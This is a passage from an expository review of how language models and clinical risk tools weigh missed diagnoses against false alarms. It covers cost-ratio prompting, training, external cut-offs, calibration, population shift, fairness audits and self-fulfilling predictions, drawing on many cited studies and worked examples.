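The team then stated a cost ratio in the prompt, from 1:100 to 100:1, and estimated the ratio again from the new decisions. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning.

- GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratio closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded with reasoning switched off.
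- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but by too little, especially when the requested ratio was extreme.

The paper describes these instructions as ordinary language that a clinical service might use, but its printed example assigns a numerical cost to each error, tells the model that it has training in decision analysis and asks it to minimise the expected cost. The results may not carry over to a vaguer instruction such as "err on the side of caution".

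For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, a requested ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50% without adding unnecessary referrals. The paper describes this as a move up the trade-off curve, but moving along an ROC curve to catch many more emergencies would normally add false alarms. Reducing one error without increasing the other means that the model started below the curve. The instruction seems to have made the model use its knowledge more consistently, besides any change in how it weighted the two errors. That would be good news for a developer, since adding a sentence to the prompt is much cheaper than retraining, but it is further evidence that weighting was not the only original problem.

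### Tests of other tools

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that searches for medical sources before it answers. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and anchoring statements had no detectable effect. It over-triaged 68.0% of non-urgent cases, about the same share as ChatGPT Health, so it did better on emergencies without much more over-triage of mild cases. Its false-alarm rate for emergency referrals might still be higher than ChatGPT Health's, because the over-triage figure also counts advice to book an ordinary appointment.

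OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies without laboratory results and other findings, and none with them. ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly more emergencies with the findings (56%) than without them (47%), but that difference could easily be chance because there were only two scenarios. OpenEvidence also declined to choose a triage level in 65 responses, all to mild cases described by symptoms alone. Jia and colleagues treat these refusals as a separate outcome, since a refusal is neither a missed case nor a false alarm. The comparison shares the original study's weakness of testing only two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis.

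Newer general-purpose chatbots have also missed emergencies in other tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Their over-triage rates across all 150 responses were closer together, at 5.3%, 6.7% and 7.3%. ChatGPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of both errors, so a different weighting of missed cases against false alarms is unlikely to be the only reason for the ranking. The vignettes differed from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so these rates do not show how much OpenAI's models have improved since January.

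## Whether a model follows the weighting it is given

A hospital that has endorsed a ratio can write it into an AI's instructions. The audit should then test whether the AI's decisions change as the ratio requires. Applying the ratio is easy in software with a visible cut-off, because the hospital moves the cut-off itself. A language model has to turn a sentence about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms into a threshold, and it may do so badly or not at all.

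### What the ratio requires

Suppose a clinic changes its ratio from 9:1 to 19:1, which lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%. Patients whose risk lies between 5% and 10% should now get treatment, and nothing should change for anyone else. An AI that follows the instruction meets these conditions:

- Its threshold moves in the right direction, down when misses become more costly and up when false alarms do.
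- The threshold moves by the right amount, here to 5% and not to 8% or 1%.
- The probability it states for each patient does not change with the costs.
- Its decisions stay the same when the clinic words the same ratio differently.

An AI can break the third condition while appearing to follow the weighting it is given. Suppose that, when told misses matter more, it lowers its threshold to 5% but also doubles every stated risk. It will then treat everyone whose original estimate was 2.5% or higher. A 2.5% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 39:1, about twice what the clinic asked for.

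In the steering experiments described earlier, which covered four diagnoses and emergency triage, the models' ratios usually moved in the right direction but often by too little or too much. Liu and colleagues tested direction and wording more systematically.

### A test with diabetes records

The researchers used a public dataset of 768 women that recorded eight items of information about each, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. They turned each record into a short description and asked four open-weight models, which anyone can download, to classify the woman's risk as HIGH or LOW. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in one of three ways: the cost of a false negative as a multiple of the cost of a false positive, how many times as costly it was to miss a patient as to flag a healthy person, or how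 many "fold more serious" a missed diagnosis was than an unnecessary alert.

A one-word answer can't show small changes, so the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the two words and calculated the log-odds of HIGH. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and a rise of 0.7 about doubles the odds.

In the mirror test, raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 should move a model towards HIGH, and changing it from 1:2 to 1:20 should move it towards LOW. With the first phrasing, the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, shifted by +0.71 and −0.24 on average. For a woman with an even chance of a HIGH answer, the first change would raise that chance to 67% and the second would lower it to 44%. Qwen-2.5-7B shifted by +0.27 both times, moving towards HIGH whenever the prompt contained a larger number, whichever error the number described. A tester who had only raised the weight on missed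 cases would have concluded that this model was following instructions.

A model passes with a given phrasing if most patients move the right way in both comparisons. The mirror test uses only selected pairs of ratios, so the researchers added a coherence test, which checks the order of the answers across all five ratios on each side. For example, if one patient's log-odds at 2:1, 3:1, 5:1, 10:1 and 20:1 are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, nine of the ten possible pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is then (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Tau is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a fully reversed one. A correct response has a positive tau on both sides.

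The table gives each model's default operating point, when the prompt stated no costs, and its average shifts with the first phrasing.

| Model | Default sensitivity | Default false-positive rate | Shift from 2:1 to 20:1 (should be positive) | Shift from 1:2 to 1:20 (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | +0.07 | +0.12 |
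| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | +0.71 | −0.24 |

By default, all four models flagged more than half of the women who did not develop diabetes. A clinic that installed one without stating a ratio would miss few cases but get a great many false alarms.

Of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing, only the two larger models with the first phrasing passed both tests. Tau was positive on both sides for 85% of patients with Qwen and 78% with Llama, compared with at most 38% in any other combination. With the third phrasing, raising the weight on a miss from 2 to 20 moved Qwen-2.5-32B sharply towards LOW, and the model moved the right way for only two of the 768 patients. A hospital that tested this model with one phrasing and installed it with another could get the opposite of what it wanted.

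The count of two depends partly on the extreme ratios. If the comparison stops at 10:1 and 1:10, five combinations meet the mirror test's majority rule. These include Llama-3.1-70B with all three phrasings, though one of those barely meets it (51% of patients on one side). Qwen-2.5-32B moved slightly back towards LOW between 10:1 and 20:1, even with the phrasing that passed the test. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the shifts were the right size.

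These models date from 2024 and had to answer in one word without reasoning first. In the triage study, newer models that reasoned before answering followed requested ratios much better, so the diabetes results are a poor guide to the best current models. They are more relevant to a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, though the mirror test works on any model.

### Information the models had but did not use

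A model might fail to follow a ratio because it never represented the ratio internally. To check this, the researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes and passes on. They averaged the activations for each of two groups of prompts, then assigned each new patient's prompt to the group whose average was closer to its activations.

This simple method distinguished women who developed diabetes from those who did not with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional statistical models on the same data. It also identified whether the prompt penalised misses or false alarms. It did so perfectly in the early layers, which is unsurprising because the two prompts are worded differently. But both kinds of information were still readable at the depth where the decision was forming.

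In Llama-3.1-70B, 68% to 94% of the internal response to a larger number in the ratio was the same whether the number applied to misses or to false alarms. This fits the behaviour of Qwen-2.5-7B, which reacted to the number and not to its meaning. The researchers conclude that the models represent the risk and the costs but do not reliably combine them. The evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the activations to see whether the decisions changed. It still suggests that auditors should not treat a model's correct restatement of the ratio as proof that the model applies it.

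### Rising penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, studied a choice between answering a question and abstaining, which resembles an AI's choice between giving advice and referring the patient to a doctor. The prompt awarded one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least:

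λ / (1 + λ)

The required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, questions from three academic benchmarks and asked for a confidence level with each answer.

Average confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose to 100, which is correct, but the models kept answering almost every question. On the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Adding an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

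The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the formula to the stated confidence themselves. On the hardest benchmark at high penalties, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides points by 1 + λ. However, all ten scores were still below zero, which is what a model would have scored by refusing every question. This is like a decision curve that lies below the line for treating no one. The models were far too confident. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from actual accuracy by 84 percentage points. On school mathematics, however, GPT-5-nano understated its confidence, so the formula slightly lowered its score by making it abstain from questions it would have got right.

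Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and stated the required confidence, from 0% to 100%, instead of a penalty. They also told the models to judge privately how likely they were to be right before choosing. All four abstained more as the threshold rose and as their confidence fell. An extra percentage point of confidence should offset exactly one point of threshold, but in these models it offset between 0.66 and 1.80 points.

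The wording of the prompt mattered here too. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 abstained from fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Thirteen of the paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold.

The two studies' results may differ because one gave the model a penalty and left it to work out the threshold, while Kumaran and colleagues supplied the threshold. This explanation does not hold generally, because Yamin and colleagues got similar results in emergency triage whether they stated a cost ratio or the matching threshold. An auditor therefore has to test each model with the exact instruction it is given.

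### Costs that the prompt leaves out

Many users never say how bad a mistake would be, so a model has to judge this from the question. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15,000 questions from medicine, law, programming and other fields. Half had a correct answer, and the rest called for a refusal, for example because information was missing or the question rested on a false premise.

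The researchers set a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each question. They repeatedly showed language models four questions and asked which would have the most and least serious consequences if an AI failed, then converted the choices into a continuous scale. In a check on 1,500 questions, the ranking from 25 human annotators correlated with the language models' ranking at 0.71. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned one point, and an unnecessary refusal lost two. The overall score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1.

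Among 20 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score (0.82) and GPT-5.4 Mini the lowest (0.64). GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest share of answerable questions (75%, against 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash), but it scored only 0.73. It refused 62% of the questions that called for refusal, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92%.

Letting models reason before answering did not reliably help. In four models it raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points, but it also made them answer more of the questions they should have refused. The overall change ranged from −0.06 to +0.03. Reasoning therefore seems less useful for deciding how cautious to be on a question than for following a stated ratio.

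The researchers also tried two instructions on four models. A hint that refusal was allowed raised scores by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to consider the risk of each question before answering raised them by 0.10 and 0.14 in two models but by about 0.01 or less in the other two, so telling a model to consider risk is a weak substitute for giving it a ratio.

UtilityBench tests knowledge as well as weighting. Half of its questions require a refusal however harmful an error would be, so a model that doesn't know enough to notice a false premise scores badly. The benchmark does show that a hospital cannot infer from a model's accuracy that the model weighs the harms of errors well.

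### Training a model to apply the ratio

In the study of six small models mentioned earlier, Yamin and colleagues tried to correct the fault through training. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission, loan defaults and machine failure. They combined each case with five cost pairs, with ratios of 1:10, 1:5, 1:1, 5:1 and 10:1, and presented the costs in eight framings. One framing described an intervention that would be wasted if the event did not occur. Others involved insurance, a bet, a choice between a flat fee and a conditional payment, or a bare statement of how much worse one error was. Changing the framing did not change the threshold, and no prompt stated it.

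Each model trained on its own original probabilities, as described earlier. Some learned to give only a probability and an action, and others to write out the calculation first. The researchers used five datasets only for testing and left two framings out of each round of training.

Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' short answers contradicted the probability given in the same answer. Training lowered this rate for every model. The improvement carried over almost completely to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unseen datasets was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The models did worse on new framings, still contradicting themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when training had included nothing similar.

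Models that wrote out their reasoning did better. After training, the three strongest contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. They gained much less than the weaker models because their error rates were already only 5% to 8% when the researchers simply asked them to reason. With wholly unfamiliar framings, three of the six models did worse after training than when simply asked to reason. A hospital that trains a model should therefore word its instructions like those in the training examples.

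Training also made costs distort the probabilities less. Before training, mentioning costs in the prompt shifted the probability stated in short answers by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance variation would explain. After training, this excess shift was 2 to 12 points. Training helped less on new subjects, where the shift was two to three times as large as on familiar ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many minutes an intervention takes. No threshold exists without both costs, so the model had to give a probability, say which cost was missing and decline to decide. With short answers, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. Always replying that the information was complete would have scored 50%. After training, five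 of the six models were right at least 93% of the time, and the smallest Gemma model was right 85% of the time.

Learning to decline made these models less accurate on complete cases, where they still chose the wrong action 12% to 27% of the time. The researchers addressed this by using two trained models in sequence. The first checks whether both costs are present and passes complete cases to the second, which specialises in choosing the action. For five of the six pairs, this gave the best overall accuracy, between 88% and 99%.

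A model that declines to answer when no ratio is stated would alert a hospital that had forgotten to provide one, instead of silently applying a default. This design would be worse for the public, since a person with chest pain needs an answer. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without a stated ratio ask for one or use a default that openly favours safety.

### A cut-off outside the model

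The hospital can also ask the language model only for a probability and leave the decision to ordinary software, which compares that probability with a cut-off. If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold formula gives the cut-off, which is 10% when a missed case is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm.

If the model's probabilities are not well calibrated, Yamin and colleagues suggest tuning the cut-off on a modest number of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The clinic tries each possible cut-off and keeps the one that does the least total harm at 9:1. If the model's estimates are twice the true risk for everyone, the best cut-off will be close to 20%, which gives the right decisions even though the probabilities are still wrong. The method is most useful for models that rank patients well but are poorly calibrated, like most of those in the triage study. It fails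 if the relation between estimated and true risk changes, so the clinic must repeat the tuning from time to time.

A cut-off of 20% corresponds to a ratio of 4:1, and the researchers point out that the clinic could put this adjusted ratio in the prompt instead. That would bring back the uncertainty about whether the model follows the ratio it is given. It could also mislead staff, who would read 4:1 in the instructions although the clinic had endorsed 9:1.

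Tuning a cut-off reliably requires data with enough errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines non-medical software that either acts automatically or sends an item to a person for review. When a wrong action counted as much as ten reviews, the formula's cut-off of 90% worked almost as well for a calibrated model as a tuned one, with an average loss per item of 0.248 against 0.234. For a badly calibrated model, the formula's loss was 0.99, about the same as having a person review everything. When a wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews, one model's tuned cut-off depended on a handful of errors, and its loss on new data was 0.90, against 0.59 for the formula. A clinic faces the same danger when it weights a missed case much more heavily than a false alarm. If it reviews 200 cases and 5% of the patients are sick, one or two of the ten sick patients with unusually low scores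 could determine the cut-off.

An external cut-off also discards any information about who is sick that affects the model's decisions but not its stated probabilities. The earlier tests found such information in every model.

### Choosing a remedy

None of these studies compared all three remedies on the same patients, but their results allow a rough comparison:

| | Prompting | Training | External cut-off |
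|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital needs | A model that has passed tests with the exact wording | A model it can retrain, and suitable examples | A stated probability and, for tuning, reviewed local cases |
| Does the threshold move as requested? | Usually in the right direction, often by the wrong amount | Almost exactly in familiar wordings, less so in new ones | Exactly |
| Does it allow for risks that are consistently too high or too low? | Only with an adjusted ratio | No, because the model learns from its own probabilities | Yes, after tuning |
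| Can it take costs from ordinary text? | Yes | Yes, and it can learn to notice a missing cost | No |

For a yes-or-no decision inside a hospital's own software, an external cut-off is the best choice if the hospital has enough reviewed cases. It applies the same weighting to every patient, and anyone can inspect it. Training a model to compare a probability with a threshold makes little sense there, because one line of code can do it without error. Training is more useful for teaching a model to interpret users' own descriptions of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, particularly for small models that otherwise do this badly.

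Prompting is the easiest remedy and may be the only practical one for a chatbot that advises patients in conversation. The hospital or developer should test it by increasing the weight given to each type of error in turn and by rewording the instruction, since the diabetes study found that some models would have passed with one error or phrasing but failed with the other. If a model keeps failing, the hospital can still apply a cut-off outside the model to its probabilities, provided that they rank patients well.

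## Wrong probabilities, changing populations and differing patients

A hospital that applies its own cut-off to a model's probabilities chooses the predicted risk at which treatment begins. The cut-off reflects how the hospital chose to weigh missed cases against false alarms only if the predicted risks are correct for its own patients. Even then, the cut-off may be wrong for patients with more or less to lose than average, and the treatment it triggers can distort the records the hospital later uses to check it.

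### Risks that are too high or too low

Suppose a clinic considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm and therefore treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%, but its model predicts only half of each patient's true risk. Treatment then begins at a true risk of 20%, as if the clinic considered a missed case only four times as bad. Take 100 patients whose true risk is 15%. The model predicts 7.5%, so the clinic leaves them untreated. This avoids 85 false alarms but misses 15 cases, which are as bad as 135 false alarms, so the net loss is equivalent to 50 false alarms. The AUC does not detect this error because it measures only how the model ranks patients, and halving every risk leaves the ranking unchanged.

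Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, measured such losses in simulations. They gave each simulated patient a correct risk and then distorted the risks in four ways without changing their order. All four distortions lowered net benefit, and three could make a model worse than having no model at all:

| Distortion | Could fall below treating everyone | Could fall below treating no one |
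|---|---|---|
| All risks too low | At thresholds below the prevalence | No |
| All risks too high | No | At thresholds above the prevalence |
| Risks too extreme | At thresholds below the prevalence | At thresholds above the prevalence |
| Risks too close to the average | No | No |

When predicted risks are too close to the average, nearly everyone falls on the same side of the cut-off. Using the model is then almost equivalent to treating everyone or treating no one, but no worse. The losses were smaller for models that ranked patients well and for thresholds near the prevalence.

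Van Calster and Vickers also studied men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, which does no good if the tissue is benign. The researchers used data from 150 Norwegian patients to build a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where its predictions were too extreme. Following the model meant sparing a patient surgery if the predicted probability of benign tissue reached a chosen threshold. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, this was worse than operating on everyone. A surgeon who thinks leaving a tumour behind is about two to nine times as bad as operating needlessly would use thresholds in that range, so the miscalibration could do real harm. Recalibrating the model removed the problem, but the researchers corrected and tested it on the same patients, so the correction looks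 better than it would elsewhere.

Recalibration replaces each stated risk with the frequency of disease among patients who received that score. Millard and colleagues propose adding a line to the decision curve to show how much this could increase net benefit. At each threshold, the analyst tries every cut-off on the model's score and plots the highest net benefit. The gap between this "upper envelope" and the model's own curve is the net benefit lost to miscalibration.

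Their example uses 10,000 simulated patients, 20% of whom have the disease. Scores average 0.6 in sick patients and 0.4 in healthy ones, with the same spread, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 20%. A clinic with a 20% threshold that read the scores as probabilities would treat everyone who scored 0.2 or more, which is nearly all patients, and the net benefit would be about 0.01. Treating only patients who scored 0.5 or more would raise the net benefit to about 0.12 with the same model. In a small study, the envelope will be too optimistic because the best of many cut-offs performs well partly by chance.

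A clinic with one fixed threshold needs correct risks only at that threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves this for any score that rises with true risk. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the usual training objective with a smooth approximation of net benefit at a chosen threshold. A model trained this way may be a poor choice for a clinic that weighs missed cases against false alarms differently.

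*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration in individual study populations reduced net benefit but had little effect on the difference in net benefit between models with similar miscalibration. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which covers appendicitis in children, reports that researchers often ignore calibration and seldom publish decision curves. A correction to a language model's probabilities applies only to the prompt and model version that produced them, so an update can undo it.

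### The same cut-off in another population

A model that was well calibrated where its developers built it can give wrong probabilities elsewhere. The table shows the vendor's cut-off A from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, at different clinics that all endorse the 9:1 trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

| Prevalence | Net benefit of the cut-off | Net benefit of treating everyone | Implied ratio |
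|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.003 | −0.100 | 33:1 to 124:1 |
| 5% | 0.029 | −0.056 | 6:1 to 24:1 |
| 20% | 0.151 | 0.111 | 1.3:1 to 5:1 |

The ROC curve is the same in every row, but the number of healthy people per sick person changes. The clinic would do better to treat no one where the disease is rare, because the cut-off produces so many false alarms per case. The cut-off still helps where the disease is common, but the vendor's more sensitive cut-off B would have a higher net benefit (0.158).

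If sick and healthy patients still get the same scores as before and only their proportions have changed, the clinic can correct the stated risks with a formula:

true odds = stated odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds in the old one)

If a model calibrated at 5% prevalence moves to a clinic with 20% prevalence, the odds of disease rise from 1/19 to 1/4, a factor of 4.75. A patient with a stated risk of 10% now has a true risk of about 35%, so a 10% cut-off implies that a missed case is 1.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, the same stated risk means a true risk of about 2%, and the cut-off implies that a missed case is 47 times as harmful.

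The formula would make predictions worse if the prevalence had changed for another reason. Suppose the new clinic sees more elderly smokers and the model already takes age and smoking into account. More patients have the disease, but the model also gives more of them a high risk, so a predicted risk of 10% is still correct. The cut-off keeps its 9:1 ratio, and multiplying the odds by 4.75 would spoil correct predictions. An auditor who combined the new prevalence with the old ROC curve would also get the wrong ratio, because the curve has changed.

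In practice, moving a model to a new population tends to involve both kinds of change. In the testicular cancer study, 52% of the Norwegian patients had benign tissue, compared with 27% in Indiana, and the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Adjusting for prevalence alone would not have been enough. It is safer to compare predicted risks with outcomes in the clinic's own patients, particularly those near the cut-off.

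### Patients with different stakes

One cut-off would not suit everyone even if the probabilities were perfect. In the prostate example, older men have less to gain from a biopsy and more to lose, partly because their cancers are more likely to be ones that would never have harmed them.

If the right threshold is 5% for the younger men and 20% for the older ones, a clinic that uses 10% for everyone will harm both groups. It will not biopsy 100 younger men with a 7% risk, so it will miss seven cancers and avoid 93 false alarms. At their ratio of 19:1, the missed cancers are as bad as 133 false alarms. It will biopsy 100 older men with a 15% risk, which will find 15 cancers and cause 85 false alarms. At their ratio of 4:1, finding those cancers justifies only 60 false alarms.

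The clinic could use a separate cut-off for each age group, or tell each man his risk and let him apply his own threshold. Millard and colleagues note a lack of evidence comparing age-specific cut-offs with a fixed one, so the argument for them rests on reasoning about benefits and harms. An audit has to allow for thresholds that differ between patients. An AI that recommended biopsies from a 5% risk for younger men and from a 20% risk for older men would look erratic to an auditor who fitted a single ratio to all its decisions.

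### Equal thresholds and unequal error rates

A common threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups of patients, even when the stakes are the same for everyone and the threshold seems fair. Suppose a calibrated model gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 30%, and a clinic that considers a missed case as bad as nine false alarms treats those at 30%.

| | East district | West district |
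|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk | 800 | 400 |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 200 | 600 |
| Sick patients | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 53% |

The model misses 40% of the sick patients in the East and 10% in the West, although it treats people with the same risk alike. To raise sensitivity in the East to 90%, the clinic would have to treat 600 of the patients with a 5% risk. It would find 30 more cases and cause 570 more false alarms, a net loss equivalent to 300 false alarms. To lower sensitivity in the West to 60%, it would have to withhold treatment from 200 people with a 30% risk, a net loss equivalent to 400 false alarms. Either way, the clinic would apply different thresholds to people with equal stakes.

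Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that if a model is calibrated in every group and each type of error does the same harm in every group, one threshold gives every group its highest net benefit. They tested the consequences on insurance records, using models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which doctors consult before prescribing statins. An ordinary model had the highest sensitivity and false-positive rate for Black patients and the lowest of both for Asian patients, in line with how often each group had heart attacks and strokes.

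The researchers then trained models with a penalty for such differences. A strong penalty nearly eliminated the differences but reduced net benefit in every group at the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, because the estimates clustered around the average risk. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk. The researchers also tested methods meant to equalise the AUC across groups or raise it in the worst-served group. After they corrected the thresholds for miscalibration, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

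These results assume that the records capture illness equally well in every group. If insurers' data missed more heart attacks among people with poor access to care, a model could match the data and still underestimate those people's risk.

A model may need information about which group a patient belongs to in order to be calibrated within each group. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a model for deciding whom to screen for diabetes. Without information on race and ethnicity, the model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients who could expect the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits.

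*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests calculating each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced, and giving priority to the group with the lowest net benefit. Changes within a group are easier to interpret than differences between groups because a group's net benefit cannot exceed its disease prevalence. A group with little disease will therefore have a low net benefit even if the model works well for it.

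### Swapping the patient's gender

Another way to look for unequal treatment is to change one fact about a patient and see whether the decision changes. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, did this with five language models. They made 9,346 pairs of written cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The models rated each case's urgency on a standard scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). In a separate condition, the researchers removed name, age and gender from both versions.

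| Model | Pairs with different levels | The same, with name, age and gender removed | Woman less urgent, per pair with man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews regard any rate above 5% in the first column of figures as a sign of sensitivity to gender. That is doubtful for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, because differences were at least as common after name, age and gender were removed. The two prompts in a pair should then be identical, so the remaining differences are probably random. The researchers measured random variation directly only in Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

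The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random variation should favour neither sex. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. When the researchers changed only the gender and kept the name, less urgent levels for the woman still outnumbered those for the man by 1.57 to 1. When they swapped one name for another of the same gender, the ratio was 1.02 to 1. Gemini showed the same tendency more weakly overall, but its ratio for chest pain was 4.83 to 1.

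A model can be right to change a patient's level when the gender is swapped, because some diseases are more common in one sex. A well-calibrated model that uses gender will do this for some patients near a threshold. DeepSeek's levels were about equally informative for both sexes, and among patients at the same level, the shares of women and men who were later in hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Young and Matthews conclude that checking calibration alone would have missed the bias. But the result would look the same if gender carried real information about who needed a hospital bed. The records can't show which explanation is right, because doctors decided whom to admit, and if they underestimated women's illnesses, the admissions reflect that error.

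The audit also cannot show whether DeepSeek estimated a lower risk for the women or used a higher risk threshold for calling them urgent, because the models gave only levels, not probabilities.

Removing name, age and gender brought DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, as expected, because the two prompts were then identical. However, the model's agreement with the triage levels hospital staff assigned fell from 0.535 to 0.446 on a scale where 1 is perfect, perhaps because age matters in triage. Telling the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. A hospital therefore has to test any remedy on the model it intends to use.

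Researchers can apply the same swap to human decisions indirectly. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trains a language model to imitate recorded triage decisions and then compares its outputs for the two versions of each patient. A difference could reflect the habits of the staff or the model's earlier training.

### Predictions that change the outcome

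All these checks compare predictions with what later happened to patients, and treatment affects what happens. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer. It uses a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for those whom the model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond best to it. With invented figures:

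| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months when all got radiotherapy | Alive at six months under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70 | 70 |

The policy takes away 20 people's chance of living six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients it predicted would die now die more often.

Calibration does change in this example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Recalibrating the model would make its predictions correct again but leave the harmful policy in place. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either the model changed nobody's treatment or the changes did not affect the outcome. Their proof covers a simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone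 or no one, and it concerns outcomes that treatment can alter. A biopsy does not change whether a man has cancer, although a clinic that biopsies only the men its model flags will learn little about whether the others have it.

Feedback can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 20 of those cases. The records will show 10 true positives and 90 false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed case 4 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 20%. It would see that only 10% of flagged patients developed sepsis and conclude that the alert is worse than having no alert, although the 30% who would have developed it untreated justify its use. An auditor using the same records would put the alert's implied weighting of missed cases against false alarms at 9:1 or higher, when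 the correct lower bound is 2.3:1.

The danger is greatest when a prediction of death can lead doctors to stop treatment. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted hospital deaths among intensive care patients with strokes, brain injuries and similar conditions. Some of the deaths in their data probably followed a decision to withdraw life support, but the databases did not record these decisions consistently, so the model may have learned doctors' past habits along with the course of the disease. At the chosen cut-off, about 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived. If doctors withdrew treatment from such patients, many who would otherwise have survived would die, and their deaths would make the model appear to have fewer false positives. Cheng and colleagues warn against using the model to decide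 whether to withdraw treatment.

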